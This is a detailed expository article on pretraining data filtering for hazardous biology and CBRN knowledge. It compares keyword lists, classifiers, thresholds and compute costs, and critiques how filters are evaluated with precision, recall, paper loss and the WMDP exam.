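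The researchers then kept a term only if at least 40 percent of its occurrences in the labeled papers were in the forget set. They chose that threshold by trying several on papers they had set aside. Because the retain set is much larger than the forget set, a term spread evenly over both would have no more than about 27 percent of its occurrences in the forget set. A term that met the threshold was therefore disproportionately common in the forget set, even if more of its occurrences were in ordinary biology. The final list had 6,178 terms.

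### The first check

A program looks for these terms in every document. If it finds fewer than two, the document goes into the training data without further review. This happened to 91.6 percent of the pretraining documents and 90.6 percent of the annealing documents. The lookups need no neural network, so they can run on ordinary processors, and a developer can split the corpus among any number of machines.

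Requiring two terms keeps the filter from flagging documents that mention only one in passing. A travel piece that praises a bakery's poolish would get through the imaginary bread filter. The article about the retiring baker mentions a poolish and a shelf of bannetons, so the program flags it, although nobody could learn to bake from it. The rule counts terms per document, so a longer document is more likely to be flagged by chance.

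*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a keyword filter that removes text about a harmless subject, AI, and lists many of the filter's terms. The researchers needed a corpus without such text to study how it affects a model's behavior. Some terms are enough to remove a document on their own, including "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "transformer" (a type of neural network). Others work only in pairs. For example, a document that contains "robot" is removed if it also contains "kills" or "dangerous".

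The researchers wrote the list by hand, aiming to catch all 230 sample documents while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus. It flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. One removed document is a podcast excerpt that mostly advertises a course on professional networking. The same rules would presumably also remove an electricity company's page about its transformers. The researchers think a filter based on rules alone is likely unsuitable for production training runs.

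According to *Position* (2026), which argues that alignment research is producing tools useful to censors, keyword matching is good at removing specific facts or historical events, whereas a model-based filter can remove more abstract concepts and viewpoints. Deciding whether an article teaches baking or merely mentions it is a task for a model-based filter.

### Removing at once, or looking again

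O'Brien and colleagues trained models with two main versions of the filter. The strong filter removes every flagged document in both pretraining and annealing. The weak filter does the same in pretraining, but during annealing it sends flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. The two models were therefore trained on the same selection of web text until annealing, the final eleventh of training.

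A second check makes sense in the annealing stage, because papers made up nearly a quarter of the text and a crude list would remove the most ordinary science there. But the versions differed less than their names suggest. O'Brien and colleagues also tried the classifier in the main stage, and all four combinations of one and two checks gave average biology exam scores within about a percentage point of each other. Using the list alone in both stages gave the lowest exam score and slightly reduced general knowledge.

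Developers often arrange filters in stages to save computing. *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a German-language model for phones, describes ordering its filters to discard as much text as possible early, so that later steps have less to process. In the biology filter, the first step, which takes little compute, clears documents instead of discarding them. No later step checks a document that contains fewer than two listed terms, so one that explained a baking technique entirely in everyday words would stay in the corpus however good the classifier was. Improving the classifier can still save more harmless documents from being discarded.

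The same arrangement is used with finished models. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a lightweight probe of the model's internal activity that screens every exchange with a user. Suspicious exchanges go to a more powerful classifier. The system adds about 1 percent to the compute needed to run the model.

Removing documents also shrinks the corpus, which would make a comparison with an unfiltered model unfair. O'Brien and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models saw their text slightly more than once. For the weak filter, they filled the gap in the annealing mix with documents that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of science about the same. So the article about the baker might appear twice if the classifier cleared it.

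### How the classifier reads a document

The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model designed to analyze text rather than write it. After fine-tuning on labeled examples, it scores a text from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to contain the unwanted knowledge. In the researchers' example, a reminder to cover one's cough matches the keyword list, but the classifier scores it low, so the filter keeps the document.

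ModernBERT can take in 8,192 tokens at once. The filter cuts longer documents into chunks, scores each chunk, and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. A typical journal article fits into a single chunk, but a book needs several. If the story of the baker were part of a 300-page village history, the filter could remove the entire history because of one page of detailed baking instructions.

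Glarou and Jaggi (2026), who test their method on medical text in *DETER*, instead average the numerical summaries of all the chunks. A single technical page then has little effect on a long document's score, so their method keeps the village history but also leaves the instructions in. Any filter that works on whole documents must either remove the history or leave the instructions in. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examines filtering individual tokens instead.

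### Setting the threshold

The filter removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105. If the score is taken as a probability, this is low enough to remove a document that the classifier considers almost 99 percent likely to be harmless. The threshold removed about 5 percent of the annealing documents. The researchers did little further tuning because they worried about fitting the filter too closely to their tests.

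They also trained a model with the threshold at 0.5, and that filter removed about 2 percent of the annealing documents. Lowering the threshold almost fiftyfold removed about two and a half times as many. Nearly a third of the annealing documents that the list had flagged scored between the two thresholds, so the filter removed them at the lower setting but kept them at the higher one.

Lowering a filter's threshold removes more of the unwanted text but also more harmless text. In Glarou and Jaggi's medical filter, the threshold that best balanced missed documents against wrongly removed ones would have left 15 percent of the medical documents in the corpus. A lower threshold removed 99 percent of them, but more than half of the documents it removed weren't medical. At a higher threshold, 94 percent of the documents the filter selected were medical, but it found only half of the medical documents.

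Glarou and Jaggi used the low threshold to clean the corpus, and O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much for a similar reason. Losing a harmless document matters little, because it is one of millions and others usually cover the same material, but a hazardous document that the filter misses can teach the model exactly what the developer wanted to keep out. Glarou and Jaggi cite earlier work in which a few such documents were enough to quickly improve a model's grasp of the subject. They used the strict threshold to choose documents for an extra training step that pushes the model away from the selected text, where a harmless document chosen by mistake would do real damage.

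### Teaching the classifier about more than papers

The expert-sorted examples were almost all scientific papers, but the filter had to classify all kinds of web pages. A classifier trained only on papers might not recognize the same content in a lecture transcript. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had a Llama model rewrite each forget-set paper three times, as a lecture, an exam and an article. They instructed it to keep all the technical terms, numbers and statistical findings in the lectures and articles. The lectures also had to include rhetorical questions and hints of a change of slide. The exams had to test knowledge likely to be unique to the paper.

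The researchers rewrote a sample of general biology papers in the same way, which should have kept the classifier from flagging text just because it sounded like a lecture. They also put all versions of a paper into the same portion of the data, so that the classifier wouldn't be tested on a rewritten copy of a paper it had been trained on.

The other addition was real web text: the roughly 75,000 flagged documents mentioned earlier, with Llama 3.3's verdicts used as labels to train the smaller model. These are the kind of documents the classifier has to handle in practice, because it only sees text that the list has flagged. Most are like the article about the baker, in that they use the subject's vocabulary but contain little of its substance.

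The finished training set had 198,184 documents. About a third were examples of what to remove: 15,231 original papers, 45,801 rewrites and 6,485 web documents. The examples to keep included texts on economics, physics, chemistry and law, so the classifier learned to pick out one area of biology rather than technical writing in general. They also included texts on offensive cybersecurity, so a developer worried about cyberattacks would need another filter.

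Using a large model as the teacher is cheap, but the small model can learn the teacher's errors. If Llama consistently mistook news reports about a disease for technical knowledge, the classifier would learn to do the same. The classifier was also trained only on English text, so its judgments may be unreliable on the many translation exercises in the annealing mix.

### What filtering costs

Developers measure computing in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that training one of their models took 3.14 × 10²² operations. Building the filter and running both checks on the whole corpus took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83 percent of the training total. The weak filter, which uses the classifier only in annealing, took 0.61 percent. These figures leave out the keyword lookups, which the researchers consider negligible.

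Most of the computation happened before the filter processed any of the corpus. Generating synthetic training text took about half of the operations, and collecting Llama's labels took another sixth. Running the classifier on the flagged documents took less than a third. A developer could reuse the finished classifier on another corpus and repeat only that last step.

The cost depends mainly on the size of the model that does the reading. A model needs about two operations per parameter to read a token, and training one took O'Brien and colleagues about 8.32 per parameter for each token. If a model with P_s parameters scans the whole corpus for a model with P_m parameters, then

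$$\frac{\text{cost of scanning}}{\text{cost of training}} \approx \frac{2 \times P_s \times D}{8.32 \times P_m \times D} \approx 0.24 \times \frac{P_s}{P_m}$$

where D is the number of tokens. D cancels out, so a larger corpus doesn't change the proportion, but a larger model makes filtering relatively cheaper. O'Brien and colleagues also think the share may fall for larger models. With Llama 3.3 as the scanner, the ratio would be about 2.5, which means that reading the corpus would have cost two and a half times as much as training the model. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, the main filtering run used no large language model at all.

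The keyword list saves little compute relative to training. In the more thorough version, the classifier read only the 8.4 percent of pretraining documents that the list had flagged. Reading all of them would have increased the classifier's compute use roughly twelvefold, to at most about 2.6 percent of the compute used for training. A developer could spare that much, and would no longer rely on the list to flag every hazardous document.

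Filtering takes a larger share of training compute when measured in chip time rather than operations. The filter used eighty chips for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18 percent of the roughly 15,600 chip-hours used to train a model. The filter probably used its chips much less efficiently than training did, and some of the time may have gone to work that doesn't need them. Neither measure includes the work of the experts who sorted the original papers.

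These figures are hard to compare with those of commercial developers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that model cards, the documents companies publish about their models, often omit how much data the company filtered and how much computing the filtering took.

### Six ways to score a document

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a different design, which they tested at Anthropic. They targeted a wider range of material, harmful information about all CBRN weapons, and compared six ways of scoring a document before choosing one.

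Name matching takes the least compute. The researchers compiled a list of names that call for extra caution, and a program measures how often they occur relative to the document's length. A long document therefore doesn't score higher just for being long, as it tends to under the two-term rule.

FastText, a simple classifier, learns from labeled examples which words and pairs of neighboring words are typical of harmful text. If it were trained to detect text about baking, it could learn that "starter dough" is a sign of baking and "starter motor" isn't. It doesn't process the meaning of a sentence as a whole. It takes more compute than name matching but orders of magnitude less than even a small language model.

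Two methods rely on what Anthropic calls a constitution, a set of rules that describes permissible and restricted content and guides the writing of synthetic training examples (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). In the first, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model on labeled examples. This model is much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and it reads the text itself, not just a selection of words. In the second, they gave the constitution to a far more expensive model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked it to flag text that broke the rules. This method needs no training, so they can change the filter by editing the instructions.

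The last two methods never ask whether a text is harmful. They compare how well two models predict it, using the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{score} = \text{loss}_{\text{base}} - \text{loss}_{\text{canary}}$$

The "canary" is a model specialized in the unwanted subject, and the base model is an ordinary one. A canary trained on chess books would predict the moves of a chess game much better than the base model, so the game would get a high score. Both models would predict a weather report about equally well, so it would score near zero. The filter compares the two models because a low loss from the canary alone might only mean that the text is easy to predict.

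Chen and colleagues made one canary by fine-tuning a model on harmful documents, and the other by putting such documents in the prompt of a model without refusal training. Both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they were also expensive, especially because two models have to process every document.

In a test on artificial documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the constitution did best, and the small fine-tuned model was a close second. But Sonnet was too expensive to run on the entire pretraining corpus, so the small model scanned it instead.

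| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | proxy knowledge in biology | harmful CBRN information |
| First check | 6,178 keywords | none |
| Classifier | ModernBERT-Large | small fine-tuned language model |
| What the classifier reads | flagged documents only | every document |
| Threshold | 0.0105 | 0.939 |
| Replacement for removed text | repeated documents | documents from a larger pool |
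| Reported cost | 0.61 to 0.83% of training | relative costs only |

The two thresholds can't be compared directly because each classifier spreads its scores differently, so 0.939 on one could be stricter or more lenient than 0.0105 on the other. Chen and colleagues use the threshold to trade off safety against usefulness. They tried a range of settings and chose one at which none of their tests of harmless ability showed a significant drop.

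The researchers also tried adding a second method to the chosen classifier. Flagging documents by name as well brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of those documents. Adding Sonnet as a second step was worse, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on the test of harmful knowledge than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones Sonnet had handled well, and that harm is hard to define in a prompt.

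In the biology filter, by contrast, a second check by ModernBERT spared nearly half of the flagged annealing documents from removal and kept most of the filter's benefit. ModernBERT is a far weaker model than Sonnet, but it had been trained on tens of thousands of web documents like those it would judge, whereas Sonnet had only a written definition of harm. The two studies suggest that suitable training examples matter more to a filter than the power of its model, but they differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

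## How collections of papers are used to test filters

Researchers can test a filter before training a model by running it on labeled documents and counting its mistakes. This takes little compute, but developers care about what the model learns, which they can measure only after training it on the filtered corpus. Researchers therefore also test how well the trained model predicts papers on the unwanted subject and how well it does on an exam. Scientific papers supply most of the material for these tests. The same collection often supplies material for several tests as well as the examples used to train the filter, which makes good results harder to interpret.

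### Sorting labeled documents

A filter can wrongly flag a harmless document or miss an unwanted one. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are unwanted, and recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter flags.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{unwanted and flagged}}{\text{all flagged}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{unwanted and flagged}}{\text{all unwanted}}$$

Recall or precision alone is weak evidence that a filter works, because a filter can get perfect recall by flagging every document and perfect precision by flagging only one, obviously unwanted document.

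O'Brien and colleagues tested their keyword list on papers from the WMDP forget set that they had not used to build it, rewritten versions of those papers, and a larger number of harmless texts. The list had a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 58 percent. When they added web documents labeled by Llama 3.3, recall stayed at 98 percent and precision fell to 44 percent.

The second mix had about 30,300 documents, of which 10,800 were unwanted. The counts below are calculated from the reported rates and rounded to the nearest hundred.

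| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 10,600 | 200 | 10,800 |
| Harmless | 13,500 | 6,000 | 19,500 |

The list flagged more than two-thirds of the harmless documents in the test mix, but only 8.4 percent of all documents in the main corpus. The test mix is very different from the web, since more than a third of it is unwanted and much of the rest is ordinary biology.

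The fall in precision from 58 to 44 percent is also less informative than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues took the web documents from those the list had already flagged, so the list was bound to flag them all again. About 1,000 were unwanted, which raised recall very slightly, and about 6,600 were harmless, which lowered precision. The reported rates match this explanation almost exactly.

The full sample of 75,000 flagged web documents is a better guide to the list's precision on the web. Llama classified 11 percent of them as unwanted. If those classifications are correct, about 89 percent of the web pages that the list flags are false alarms.

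Recall matters more for safety, but the evidence on it is weaker. The 98 percent figure comes from scientific papers and rewrites of them. Most of the rewrites were meant to keep the papers' technical terms, so a list of such terms should find these documents easily. Recall on ordinary web text has not been estimated, because Llama labeled only the flagged documents and nobody checked the other 375 million for unwanted material that the list had missed.

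Even a small share of unwanted documents among those the list didn't flag could substantially lower its recall. Llama's 11 percent implies that the list caught about 4 million unwanted documents in the main corpus. If one in a thousand unflagged documents were unwanted, the list would have missed 375,000, and its recall would still be above 90 percent. If one in a hundred were unwanted, recall would be only about half. Both rates are hypothetical, but labeling a random sample of several thousand unflagged documents would show which is closer. O'Brien and colleagues conclude from their test that the filter likely removes the vast majority of proxy documents. That conclusion is reasonable for papers, but it is an extrapolation for other kinds of documents.

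They report no precision or recall for ModernBERT, the weak filter's classifier, only that it did better than two older models of the same type. Readers have to infer how well it works from the language models trained on the text it let through.

### High scores on unrepresentative documents

Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single number, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

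F1 is 1 for a perfect filter and drops sharply if either precision or recall is low. The keyword list scores 0.73 on the labeled papers and 0.61 when the web documents are included.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported much higher scores for their CBRN classifiers, 0.96 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules and 0.94 for the small fine-tuned model. They had no labeled documents to test on, so they used Sonnet to generate some. A version without refusal training produced the harmful documents by answering questions from the WMDP exam, and the ordinary version produced the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge.

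Sonnet therefore wrote the documents it later had to tell apart, which may have given it an advantage. The documents were also unusually tidy, since an answer to an exam question presumably stays on its subject, while a real web page may contain one technical paragraph in a long article about something else.

The real corpus was harder to filter. The prompted Sonnet had the best F1, but adding it as a second step made the filter worse. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

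They also read samples of what the classifiers had flagged and found that the material was harmful. This is a useful check on precision, but it can't show what a filter missed. F1 alone doesn't show how much a filter missed either. A score of 0.94 could mean a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.90, or the reverse, and the first filter would miss five times as many harmful documents as the second.

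In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tested their classifiers on real text. The classifiers were meant to filter out medical content, a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. About three-quarters of the 128,000 labeled documents were academic papers, and the rest were web pages. The document classifier scored 0.92 on held-out documents from this mix and 0.94 on web pages alone. On the same two tests, the classifier for individual tokens scored 0.86 and 0.89, while one based on ModernBERT-Large scored 0.79 and 0.81.

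Scores were higher on web pages than on the mix, so a classifier trained mostly on papers can apparently handle web pages, at least when the subject is as broad as medicine and the training examples include some web pages. But Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the documents, so an F1 of 0.94 means close agreement with Sonnet, including any mistakes it makes consistently.

Rathi and Radford also found that classifiers with higher scores made better filters, whereas Chen and colleagues found the opposite. The most likely explanation is that Rathi and Radford's test documents came from the same sources as the text they wanted to filter.

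### Predicting papers the model has never seen

A sorting test can't show what a model learns from the text that remains. For that, Rathi and Radford trained models on filtered and unfiltered text and compared their loss on papers. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual token x_i after reading the ones before it. If a model gives every token a probability of one in ten, L is 2.3. If it gives every token one in twenty, L is 3.0. The papers must be *held out*, meaning that the models didn't train on them, because otherwise a low loss could reflect memorization of those particular papers.

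The test uses PubMed articles to represent medicine, the unwanted subject, and bioRxiv articles to represent biology, the subject closest to it. Papers from arXiv and from PhilPapers, an archive of philosophy, represent everything else. An ideal filter would raise the model's loss on PubMed and leave its loss on the other collections unchanged.

The bioRxiv figure is the most informative of these, because a filter that removed all of biology would also raise the loss on PubMed. A model trained on few medical papers will also be bad at predicting their style, including the order of the sections and the stock phrases about patients and controls, as well as their facts. Biology papers share many of these conventions, so if the loss rises much more on PubMed than on bioRxiv, an unfamiliar format is unlikely to be the main reason.

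To make the sets more distinct, Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4 to remove non-medical papers from the medical set and medical papers from the other sets. They then removed unrelated words with the same method they had used to label data for their token classifier.

This test is useful mainly because it works on small models. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models did so badly on medical exams, even without filtering, that the exams could not show any effect of filtering. Loss can show gradual differences long before a model can choose the right answer. The test also doesn't require anyone to write questions, so researchers can run it on any subject with enough papers.

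The drawback of using loss is that it is an average over every word of a paper, and most of those words have nothing to do with the facts a developer worries about. A modest rise in loss could mean that the model lacks a few crucial facts or that it is slightly worse at everything.

Loss can also bias comparisons between filtering methods. In one of Rathi and Radford's methods, the medical words stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Its loss on those words goes up almost by design, even if it has learned something about medicine from them. So Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models with exams and open-ended questions.

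Filtering can also complicate comparisons because a model trained on filtered text usually trains on more of everything else. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which tested the removal of biology, the filtered models had a lower loss on other subjects than the unfiltered one because more of their training had gone into those subjects. Glarou and Jaggi found the same small improvement on general web text in their medical experiments. One filter may therefore seem to do less damage than another only because it left more of the training for general text. *Beyond Data Filtering* accounts for this by comparing methods at the same loss on retained subjects, once for general knowledge and once for subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry.

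Glarou and Jaggi added a measure that combines loss with an exam. They gave the model an exam question and measured its loss on the text of the correct answer. In their largest model, document filtering raised this loss by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and 0.03 on general ones. A developer would hope for this order, but the filter also clearly affected biology, the neighboring subject, where the loss rose about a third as much as in medicine.

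### An exam that rewards guessing

Most results about hazardous knowledge come from the WMDP exam, whose biology part has 1,273 questions. Random guessing should score 25 percent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46 percent.

They then gave three large language models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 got 55 percent right, Llama 4 Scout 51 percent and OLMo 2 50 percent. All three were right on 405 questions, or 32 percent of the exam. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on only about 20. The exam might have been in their training data, but that is unlikely for Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly ends three months before the exam came out.

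For example, suppose the correct answer to a question on a baking exam is that a long, cool rise gives enzymes more time to develop flavor, and the other options are "to save flour", "to kill the yeast" and "to cool the oven". Someone who has never baked might choose the correct answer because it is the longest and most detailed, while a baker would choose it because the others are absurd. Neither needs to see the question, but only the person who has never baked is exploiting a flaw in the exam.

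O'Brien and colleagues removed all 405 questions, leaving a "robust" exam of 868. This is a cautious choice, and the scores suggest that it discards some good questions along with the bad ones. The unfiltered model got 73 percent of the removed questions right and the model with the weak filter got 57 percent. If those questions had required no biology, filtering biology out of the training data shouldn't have made so much difference. (It's also possible that the unfiltered model had learned from biology texts what a correct answer tends to sound like.)

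Their other repair is to hide the options. In this *cloze* version, the model sees only the question, and the researchers calculate how probable it finds each of the four answers as a continuation:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{j} \log p(a_j \mid \text{question}, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1})$$

Here a_j is the jth token of answer a, and |a| is the answer's length. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Every extra token lowers the total probability, so dividing by length keeps shorter answers from having an unfair advantage. The model gets each answer separately and can't compare them, which rules out questions with answers such as "all of the above". O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 questions that don't work in this form. The other 1,076 make up the cloze exam.

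Both repairs make the exam a more accurate measure of knowledge, but they leave less room to detect a filter's effect. The unfiltered model scored 53 percent on the original exam, 43 percent on the robust version and 36 percent on the cloze version. Guessing would score 25 percent, so a filter can remove up to 28 points on the original exam but only 11 on the cloze version. With about a thousand questions, chance alone can move a score by about three points in either direction. The repaired exams can therefore show that filtering works, but they can't reliably rank two filters whose scores differ by a point or two.

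A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed so many biology quizzes that the model never got used to the format. Unfamiliarity with a format can lower scores a lot. When Rathi and Radford trained their largest models on about 122,000 practice examples, the models' accuracy on similar questions rose from 23 percent to 66 percent.

To check whether the filtered model scored lower because it was unfamiliar with the multiple-choice format, O'Brien and colleagues trained their finished models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their keyword list flagged. On the robust exam, the unfiltered model improved from 43.6 to 45.6 percent and the filtered one from 33.9 to 35.8 percent. The gap stayed just under ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain it. Both models had probably had enough practice with the format already, because the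 annealing mix included a large collection of sample questions and answers.

Researchers have looked less closely at the cybersecurity part of WMDP, but it may have similar flaws. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 of its questions after an attempt to reverse unlearning. The correct answer was the longest option in 52 percent of the 21 questions on which the model's accuracy had risen, but in only one of the other seven. Some of the knowledge that seems to return after unlearning may therefore just be better guessing, although 28 questions are far too few to be sure.

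The exam would still have limitations with better questions. Li and colleagues, who wrote it, point out that it can't test whether a model would give someone useful information at the right moment in a longer project, and that its questions aren't updated as threats change. They warn that relying on it alone may produce "a false sense of model safety". Rathi and Radford add that the existing tests either require large models or measure knowledge, when the concern is capability.

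### When one collection does every job

These tests aren't independent of the filters. O'Brien and colleagues used the WMDP forget set to define unwanted content, build their keyword list and train their classifier. The set also includes the papers behind the exam questions. To test whether later training could restore the missing knowledge, the researchers trained the models on the same set. They also used its papers to write new questions testing what models do with a relevant abstract in the prompt. Other studies reuse their material in similar ways.

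| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | proxy biology | medicine | CBRN weapons |
| Sorting test | forget-set papers, rewrites, web pages | papers, including PubMed, and web pages | answers to WMDP and MMLU questions |
| Test of the trained model | WMDP biology exam | loss on PubMed, medical exams, open questions | WMDP exam |
| Text for later training | forget set | PubMed | not tested |

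A filter and an exam built from the same collection of papers can share an omission, even though the language models never trained on the exam. They naturally cover the same ground because they concern the same subject. Suppose the experts who collected the papers on bread forgot about sourdough. The keyword list would contain no sourdough terms, the classifier would have no examples of it, and the exam wouldn't mention it. A model trained on the filtered text could know a lot about sourdough and still appear on every test to know nothing about bread.

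The overlap may also exaggerate how much knowledge a model has lost. If the filter is especially good at removing the papers behind the questions, scores will fall further than the model's knowledge of the subject as a whole. Researchers could check this by comparing scores on questions based on papers used to build the filter with scores on questions based on papers held back from it. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't do that because Li and colleagues didn't publish which question came from which paper.

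The retain set has a related weakness, because it leaves out papers with keywords on the exam's topics. This makes the labels cleaner, but it removes many of the borderline papers that are common in a real corpus and that a filter is most likely to misclassify.

In the tests of later training, the overlap between the papers and the exam makes the test harder for the filter to pass. If a model still does badly after training on the papers the exam was based on, that is stronger evidence that the filter works than if the model had trained on loosely related text. But the result doesn't show how the model would respond to a different collection.

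The forget documents also match the exam more closely in biology than in cybersecurity. *SHRED* (2026), which presents an unlearning method, searched the forget documents for the longer words in each correct answer. At least one such word appeared for 92.9 percent of the biology questions but only 46.1 percent of the cybersecurity questions. These figures are upper limits, because a document can contain a word from the answer without teaching the answer. When the researchers read five of the cybersecurity matches, four were coincidences, and the fifth document taught something similar to the answer but not the answer. They estimate that the forget documents cover perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the cybersecurity exam.

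Five matches are weak evidence for that estimate, and the inspection didn't cover the biology matches. Still, the inspection suggests that the circularity is mainly a problem in biology. In cybersecurity the opposite could happen. A developer might remove everything resembling the forget documents, see the score barely change, and wrongly conclude that the filter had missed them.

Some checks reduce this worry. If papers and their rewrites are both held out of the filter's training, testing the filter on them can show that it has learned more than a list of particular documents. Tests on unrelated subjects show whether a low exam score reflects a generally worse model. O'Brien and colleagues used questions on physics, law and many other subjects, and separate questions on school and college biology. They left virology out of these tests because it overlaps too much with WMDP. That makes sense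 for separating wanted from unwanted knowledge, but the tests then can't measure how much ordinary virology the model lost, and virology is the subject most at risk.

The most convincing check is a test written by people who had nothing to do with the filter. The medical studies come closest. Rathi and Radford used questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, which don't depend on their classifier or their choice of papers. Glarou and Jaggi also used questions from these exams. This was particularly important for them because their classifier had also selected the web documents on which they measured medical loss, and they acknowledge that the loss measurement and the filter may therefore share blind spots.

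None of these studies has an equivalent for hazardous biology. Creating one would require a second group of experts, working from their own threat models and selection of papers, to write an exam that the filter's developers hadn't seen. At the price of the first exam, this would cost around $200,000, a little under half the price of O'Brien and colleagues' contract for pretraining compute.

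## What document filters take out, and what the trained models then know

O'Brien and colleagues filtered out tens of millions of documents, most of them probably harmless. Models trained on the remaining text did much worse on the biology exam than models trained on unfiltered text, and about as well on general tests. Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect in the same direction. How useful these results are depends on what the filters removed and how much lost knowledge the tests could detect.

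### What the filters removed

O'Brien and colleagues report that their strong filter, which uses only the keyword list, removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents (about 34.5 million web documents) and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents (about 8.3 million). The weak filter removed the same web documents, but its classifier reduced removals from the annealing mix to 4.96 percent, or about 4.4 million documents.

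Most of the removed annealing documents were Semantic Scholar papers or web pages. O'Brien and colleagues show the split only in a chart, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. If the strong filter flagged the same share of web pages in annealing as in pretraining, it removed about 1.7 million web pages and 6.6 million documents from other sources. Most of those 6.6 million were papers, so the filter probably removed about a fifth of the 31 million papers and abstracts in the annealing mix. The weak filter removed at most a seventh of them, an upper bound that assumes it removed nothing else.

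To see what kinds of text the filters removed, O'Brien and colleagues read several randomly chosen documents from each source. They call this "a modest qualitative study". They didn't measure the filters' error rates on the real corpus, because labeling that much text is hard. They print twelve of the documents that the weak filter removed, two from each of six sources.

Four of the twelve have nothing to do with biology. One is a Wikipedia article about a 2020 college basketball tournament, which ended after one day because of COVID-19. The second is a web page about oil prices, which had fallen as traders worried about a new variant of the virus. The third is a set of sentences to translate into French, one of which mentions centers that monitor drought. In the fourth, a programmer asks how to stop competitors from reverse-engineering a desktop application.

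The classifier may have removed the tournament and the oil report because both use the vocabulary of the pandemic. It was trained only on English text, which may explain why it removed the translation exercise. The removal of the programmer's question is harder to explain, since the training examples included cybersecurity texts that the classifier was supposed to keep. But the threshold was so low that even a low score was enough to remove a document.

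That question came from Stack Exchange. O'Brien and colleagues think most of the removals from that site were mistakes, and the two filters disagreed about it far more often than about papers or web pages.

Twelve documents are too few to estimate an error rate, and taking two from each source greatly underrepresents the papers. Both papers in the sample are medical abstracts. One reviews the evidence that infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, and the other compares molecules in the blood of hepatitis patients and healthy people. Neither looks dangerous, but it is less clear that the filter was wrong to remove them.

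### Medicine and public health

O'Brien and colleagues report that the papers the filters removed were commonly about biomedicine, public health and virology. They also consider the removal of Wikipedia articles on drugs and antibiotic resistance probably correct. One of the printed examples is a short encyclopedia article on why doctors combine antibiotics. Even a filter that made no mistakes would therefore remove text that doctors and patients have good reasons to read, because it targets a subject area in which nearly all the work is medical.

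Both filters also removed harmless web documents by mistake, roughly 31 million if about 89 percent of flagged pages are false alarms, as Llama's labels suggested. Nontechnical writing about the economic and social effects of COVID-19 was a common false positive. The filtered text therefore probably contains less than it should about school closures, lockdowns and supply shortages. Many such articles would have passed the filters, however, and nobody has tested whether the removals reduced the model's knowledge of these events.

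In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues say they were surprised by how little performance dropped when they removed almost a tenth of the training data. They now suspect that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. Their scores support that for general knowledge, but they report no separate scores for virology, clinical medicine or public health, the subjects where filtering is most likely to have hurt performance.

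### Scores on the biology exam

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens with the same settings, so differences between them should come from the data. Comparisons like this are rare. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out some viral genomes, but nobody knows how well the model would have done if it had trained on them.

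The table gives scores in percent. The repaired exam omits the guessable questions, and the next column shows the cloze version. Guessing would score 25 percent on both. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

| Training data | Repaired exam | Options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Mild filter | 38.0 | 29.4 | 44.1 | 55.8 |
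| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |

The weak and strong filters both reduced the model's score to about chance when the answer options were hidden. When the options were shown, the filtered models still scored 9 to 10 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. The blog post says the best filters reduced the exam score to near chance, which is true only when the options are hidden.

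The difference has two plausible explanations. A model may have learned enough about a subject to recognize the right answer, but not enough to assign it a high probability without seeing the alternatives. Or it may have learned none of the specific facts and rule out wrong options using ordinary biology or patterns learned from other quizzes.

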